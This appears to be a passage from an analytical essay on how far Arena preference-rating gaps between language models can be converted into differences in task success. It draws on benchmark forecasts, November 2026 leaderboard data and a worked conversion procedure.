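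Even a good estimate of the recognition rate a leaves a wide range for the true gap. About 320 independent votes give a 95% margin of 5 percentage points around a rate of 70%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 108 to 191 rating points. If A's observed lead over B is 97 points, the gap under a perfect judge could be anywhere from 211 to 519. A sample of this size can therefore show that recognition is poor, but it allows only a rough correction.

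Giving voters more time can reveal a hidden difference between models even when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can randomly assign people to vote as usual or to spend several minutes with a search engine and calculator before choosing. If model A's share of the votes is 55% in the ordinary group and 65% in the group given more time, the log-odds roughly triple. Provided that the default hasn't changed and voters don't exaggerate the true difference, the ordinary votes captured at most a third of that difference. If the share stays at 55%, the models may be close, or the extra time may not have been enough.

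Expert voters can serve the same purpose if they see the same answers as everyone else. Weighting voters by a fitted reliability, as Liu and colleagues did, helps less. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that such weights yield less noisy estimates when voters differ in reliability. But if all the voters overlook the same kind of error, no weighting of their votes can reveal it.

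Response times are easy to record and contain information that votes lack. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The researchers set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold from person to person.

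Xing recommends collecting response times to tell true near-ties from hidden differences. Response times may not work as well for written answers. Someone who overlooks a false step in a proof thinks the two proofs are equally good, and should take about as long as someone comparing two correct ones. Reading time also depends on length. A slow vote suggests that the voter found the choice difficult, but we need a known correct answer or a more careful second look to find out whether there was a real difference.

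## Converting a rating gap into a difference in task success

Voters' habits would matter much less if a rating point always corresponded to the same difference in task success. Anyone could then estimate that difference from a few models with known results and apply it to every other pair.

### Forecasting benchmark scores from ratings

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) assumed such a rate when they used Arena ratings to forecast scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable results. Their method has two steps:

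rating = c × release date + d

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^−(m × rating + n))

The first step fits a straight line through the frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. The second fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to all the models. This curve is a straight line in logits, so a gap of 100 rating points always corresponds to the same difference in the log-odds of success, whether the models are weak or strong. Each benchmark has its own slope m.

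To test the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Predictions from a model's actual rating had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 8.0 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for predictions from its release date. For frontier models, predicting a rating from the release date and then a score from that rating gave an error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. The ratings clearly carried information about task success. But A and B, at 99% and 95%, differ by only 4 points, which is half the error of predictions from actual ratings.

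If a rating gap equaled the gap in success log-odds, m would be 0.58 logits per 100 points on every benchmark. The scores that Pimpale and colleagues list show how far it can be from that. Qwen2.5 72B led Gemma 2B by 269 points, or 1.55 logits:

| Benchmark | Gemma 2B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gap in logits | Multiple of the rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 27% | 86% | 2.81 | 1.8 |
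| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 14% | 56% | 2.06 | 1.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 32% | 73% | 1.75 | 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28% | 38% | 0.45 | 0.3 |

Part of the spread comes from guessing. GPQA offers four options per question, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software bugs, a straight line fitted to the logits of the 14 rated models' success rates rises by 1.3 logits per 100 rating points. That is 2.3 times the one-to-one rate, so rating gaps understated the differences in success on this kind of work. Individual pairs can fall far from the line. GPT-4o mini, rated 1274, fixed 7.8% of the bugs, while the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated 1268, fixed 26.9%. The lower-rated model was ahead by 1.47 logits, equivalent to 255 rating points at the one-to-one rate.

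Task success also depends on the software around the model. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the bugs with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, and 62% with the best public software built around it. That gain is equivalent to 209 rating points.

### How the forecast line fared

The published line rises by 159 points a year. By mid-2025 the leading models were above it, and by late 2026 they were well below:

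| Model | Rating on the line | Arena rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 1375 | 1418 | +43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 1384 | 1455 | +71 |
| GPT-5 (high), August 2025 | 1406 | 1442 | +36 |
| Top of the text board, November 22, 2026 | 1613 | 1527 | −86 |

The excess in 2025 may mean that models had become more persuasive, or it may arise because the line closely matches the open-weight models (those anyone can download) in the backtest, while the best proprietary models were above it from the start. The line gives OpenAI's o1 a rating of 1304 for December 2024, but Pimpale and colleagues list it at 1335. A line through the seven frontier models in their separate table of agent results rises by only 77 points a year and reaches 1469 in November 2026, which is 58 points too low instead of 86 too high. Seven models are evidently too few to determine a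 trend well enough to extend it for two years.

The rating scale has also moved, so models that had not changed gained points. GPT-4o mini had 1274 points in the early-2025 data, but in November 2026 it ranked just above gpt-oss-20b, which Arena had rated at 1317 earlier in the year. By the same comparison, Llama 3 70B rose from 1206 to about 1277, and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 1268 to at least 1342. Inferring ratings from ranks is imprecise, but the rise seems to be between 40 and 100 points.

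Style control probably accounts for some of the unevenness. Arena found that it lowers GPT-4o mini and raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made it the default shortly before the ratings in the table's first three rows. Arena then began giving less weight to frequently shown pairs in July 2025, removed voters with anomalous patterns in September, and rebuilt its data pipeline in January 2026. It reports that the new pipeline hardly changed the rankings, but the gaps between ratings can change even when the rankings don't.

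A shift of this size could explain the whole excess of mid-2025, if it had happened by then, but it makes the later shortfall larger. On the scale of early 2025, the top score of 1527 would be roughly 1430 to 1490, which is 120 to 180 points below the published line.

Slower progress on tasks probably doesn't explain that shortfall. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. Over the same period, the top Arena rating, corrected for the shift, rose no faster than the flatter line, so it doesn't show the acceleration seen in the benchmarks.

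### The boards of November 2026

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text board using 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1501. This 26-point gap implies that Gemini 4 Carbon would win 53.7% of votes against Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5.2, new to the board that week, had 1502 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had 1503. The weekly summary by IT之家 lists both at 1503.

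Arena has a separate board for front-end development, which means building the part of a website that visitors see. There, voters can look at the finished page and try it out. Fable 5.2's lead over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is much larger on that board:

| | Text | Front-end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 1824 ± 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1488 ± 4 | 1659 ± 6 |
| Lead | 15 ± 10 | 165 ± 17 |
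| Expected share of votes | 52.2% | 72.1% |

The text and front-end boards probably measure different things. If the front-end lead were the true difference and inattentive voting shrank it on text, attention would have to be eleven times greater on the front-end board. The requests differ between the boards, and presumably so do the people who make them. Fable 5.2 also ran at "Max" effort on text but "xHigh" on front-end, while Kimi K3 ran at "Max" on both. The effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

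An earlier pair of models ranked in opposite order on the text and front-end boards. In the first week of September, according to IT之家, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 1507 to 1489 on text but trailed it by 1629 to 1674 on front-end. Front-end gaps are therefore not just text gaps multiplied by a positive constant, since that can't turn an 18-point lead into a 45-point deficit.

Ratings also change over time. Fable 5 had 1654 points on the front-end board when Arena (2026) published it on June 19, and 1629 in September. Stronger competitors arrived in between, and in July Arena discarded all of Fable 5's front-end votes from before July 1. Comparing the June rating with a rival's September rating would add 25 points to the gap for reasons unrelated to either model's ability.

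### The same models on completed tasks

The table puts these ratings next to two measures of task success. One is a September 2026 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other is the share of 60 software-engineering tasks that models completed in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task). The engineering tasks require models to navigate unfamiliar systems and spot hidden risks.

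| Model | Text rating | Front-end rating | Capabilities Index | DAYJOB tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1769 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | – | – | 16.1% |
| Muse Wonder | 1512 | – | – | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 1819 | – | 45.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 | – | 162.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | – | 155.0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 | 1824 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 | – | – | 32.2% |
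| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 | – | 155.9 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1488 | 1659 | 157.3 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1484 | 1670 | 156.4 | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1482 | 1683 | – | 16.7% |

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a useful check because it contains no votes. It leaves out Elo-style leaderboards because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. For each benchmark, it fits a logistic curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. The slopes of these curves differ, so the same gap in index value corresponds to different gaps in success log-odds on different benchmarks, even though the index is built from task results.

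Fable 5 is 7.5 points above Opus 4.6 on the index and one point above it on Arena's text board. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, which evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. If that relationship still holds, Fable 5's time horizon is almost three times as long as Opus 4.6's. The size of the gap is uncertain, because an earlier edition of the index from Epoch AI put it at 5.5 points, with overlapping margins of error. The index also gives a model the same value at every effort setting, whereas Arena lists the settings separately.

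The evidence on Kimi K3 is weaker. It scores above Opus 4.6 on the index and 15 points below it on text, but the two models' margins of error on the index overlap. Epoch AI also sees some signs that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would inflate Kimi K3's index score.

DAYJOB contradicts the text board more directly. Muse Wonder leads Fable 5.1 by 10 points on text, yet Fable 5.1 completed twice as many of the tasks, a lead of 0.91 in log-odds, or 157 rating points. Both models ran at "Max" on both boards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 31.1% of the tasks but isn't in Arena's top 15 for text, so its rating there is at least 27 points below Gemini 4 Argon's. With only 60 tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, which is too wide to rank models with similar scores, but a twofold difference is unlikely to be luck. A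 harder objection is that most visitors to Arena's text board aren't asking for software architecture. The ratings may accurately reflect which answers those visitors prefer and still be useless for choosing a model to do engineering work.

Other tests show almost no difference between models. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran models three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and Fable 5 in 57 (90%), and Kimi K3 also scored 90%. The one-run difference between the Fable models converts to 35 rating points, with a margin of error of more than 200. When models succeed in nearly every run, differences in task success are as hard to measure as differences in preference.

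Arena now also measures agents at work. Its *Coding Index* (2026) uses over a million sessions in which people gave agents real coding jobs. Fable 5.2 leads with 1487 points, 107 ahead of Opus 5.5 and 196 ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which beats Fable 5.2 on text. But the index also counts praise and complaints, how well a model takes correction, and how reliably it uses the command line. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 is 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 and only 45 ahead of Carbon, so most of the 196-point lead seems to come from something other than finished tasks. Opus 5.5 scores 58 points higher for task completion at "Max" effort (1334) than at "High" (1276). These scores look like preference ratings, but they come from behavior in sessions, so a 400-point gap need not mean ten-to-one odds.

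### A procedure for converting a gap

Several of the effects in earlier sections shrink a vote share towards 50% by a known factor, and the factors multiply. Let s be the higher-rated model's score with ties as half wins, and u the undecided share. Let w be the share of decisive votes on requests where exactly one answer is right, and a the chance that a voter recognizes the right one. If taste splits evenly on all the other requests, then

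s − 1/2 = (1 − u) × w × (2a − 1) × (d − 1/2)

where d is the share that the model would win under the ideal judge. Its logit is the gap in task-success log-odds, as long as the two models fail independently. The conversion runs this formula backwards.

1. Identify the number. Note the board, the date and each model's effort setting, and use the rating without style control. Arena has also published scores from reward models since July 30, 2026, which are programs that predict human preferences. Neither these nor the ratings that Arena combines with fact checks are plain records of votes.
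2. Recover the decisive odds. Count the votes between the two models if the data are public. Otherwise turn the published gap into s and divide s − 1/2 by 1 − u, taking u from the same pair if possible. A result above 1/2 means that the value of u is wrong, or that the product rule fails for this pair.
3. Bound the judges. Check a sample of the requests to estimate w, and plant errors in correct answers to estimate a. Without measurements, use wide ranges for both.
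4. Compute d at both ends of those ranges, and include the margin of error of the votes.
5. Report the range if every value in it would lead to the same decision. Otherwise decline to convert, and say only which model voters preferred.

In the running example of 10,000 tasks, A and B get different results on 590. Suppose voters pick a winner on all 590 and recognize the right answer 70% of the time. On another 5,910 tasks, they choose by taste and split evenly, and they are undecided on the remaining 3,500. A then gets 375 of the 590 votes on the tasks where results differ. Its overall score is 50.8%, and its published lead is 5.6 rating points.

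Now suppose that a reader sees only the 5.6 points and knows that 35% of the votes were undecided. The gap in task success depends almost entirely on what the reader assumes about w and a:

| Decisive votes where exactly one answer is right (w) | Chance of recognizing it (a) | Implied gap in task success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9 points |
| 30% | 90% | 36 points |
| 20% | 80% | 72 points |
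| 10% | 80% | 151 points |
| 9.1% | 70% | 287 points |
| 5% | 80% | 402 points |
| 10% | 60% | Impossible (d exceeds 100%) |

The fifth row is the true one, but we can't tell that from the votes. The lead is also hard to detect, since it takes nearly 10,000 votes between A and B to make the margin of error as small as the lead.

Votes based on taste may also split unevenly. If B gets 52% of them, it receives 3,288 decisive votes to A's 3,212 and ranks above A, even though B fails five times as often. The only sensible course for this pair is not to convert the rating gap into a difference in task success.

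Fable 5.2's 165-point lead on front-end is a better candidate, because a broken website is easy to notice. Suppose a quarter of the votes are undecided, 80% to 100% of the decisive ones are between a site that works and one that doesn't, and voters recognize the working site at least 90% of the time. The gap in task success would then be between 235 and 555 points. If Kimi K3 built a working site 80% of the time, Fable 5.2 would build one 94% to 99% of the time. Someone who needs a success rate above 90% could choose Fable 5.2 on that basis. But these inputs are guesses, and the 80% to 100% range is probably too high, because with models this strong both sites must often work. When they do, people presumably choose the better-looking one, and Fable 5.2's sites may just look better.

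Measuring w requires checking which answers are right, and those checks already give both models' success rates. Checking 1,000 tasks per model would give the 287-point gap directly, with a margin of about 120 points. That is as precise as 1,000 votes from a flawless judge, and it needs no assumptions about voters. Conversion is worthwhile mainly when someone else has collected the votes and checking more than a small sample would be too expensive.

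### What a constant can absorb

Pimpale and colleagues' slope m is one way to calibrate ratings. It comes from models with known results, so it accounts for anything that shrinks every rating gap by the same factor. The table sorts the effects by whether a constant like m can correct for them.

| Effect | What it does to rating gaps | Can one constant correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| A different zero, or a shift of the whole scale | Nothing | Not needed |
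| A different unit, or equally weak attention to every difference | Multiplies all gaps by one factor | Yes |
| Half wins, if every pair has the same undecided share | Shrinks large gaps more than small ones | Roughly, for small gaps |
| Voters who sometimes pick the wrong answer | Shrinks gaps and limits their size | Roughly, for small gaps |
| Style, family resemblance, effort settings | Changes each pair's gap by a different amount | No |
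| The mix of requests, and how many of them both models can do | Changes the gap from one kind of request to another | No |
| Stricter voters, new sources of votes, new rules | Changes the gap over time | Only for a single date |

The two "roughly" entries work for small leads because the curve from vote shares to log-odds is almost straight near 50%. If 35% of votes are undecided, for example, counting each one as half a win for each model reduces a small lead by about 35%, but a 287-point lead by 43%.

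A constant conversion rate can't account for style and resemblance because their effects vary between pairs of models. In the early-2025 data, the average rate on SWE-bench would predict that GPT-4o mini was slightly better at fixing bugs than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was far worse. The rate also depends on the pair in the DAYJOB results, where Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro give 4.3 logits per 100 points on text, while Fable 5.1 and Muse Wonder give a negative rate.

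The conversion depends on the kind of request, because both task success and voters' ability to check it vary by subject. In Arena's fact checks, models were largely accurate on mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions. A conversion constant estimated from mathematical tasks may therefore not hold for legal ones, where models make more false claims and voters may be less likely to catch them.

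A conversion constant also goes out of date as models approach perfect scores. Exactly one of A and B is correct on 590 requests in 10,000. For models at 99.9% and 99.5%, that number is only about 60, although the gap in log-odds is nearly the same. If people keep voting by taste at the same rate, w falls about tenfold, and the rating gap falls with it. A constant estimated from 2024 models would therefore make today's leaders look closer in reliability than they are, and the error would grow as each new generation gets more requests right.

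A constant can still be useful for a narrower purpose. A company could take eight or ten models whose success on its own tasks it has measured, fit one slope to their ratings from a single board on a single date, and test the slope by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its success. If the typical error is half a logit, the company can use the slope to distinguish a model that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, a gap of 1.56 logits, but not 95% from 93%. It will need to replace the slope when the board changes its rules or the company changes its tasks.
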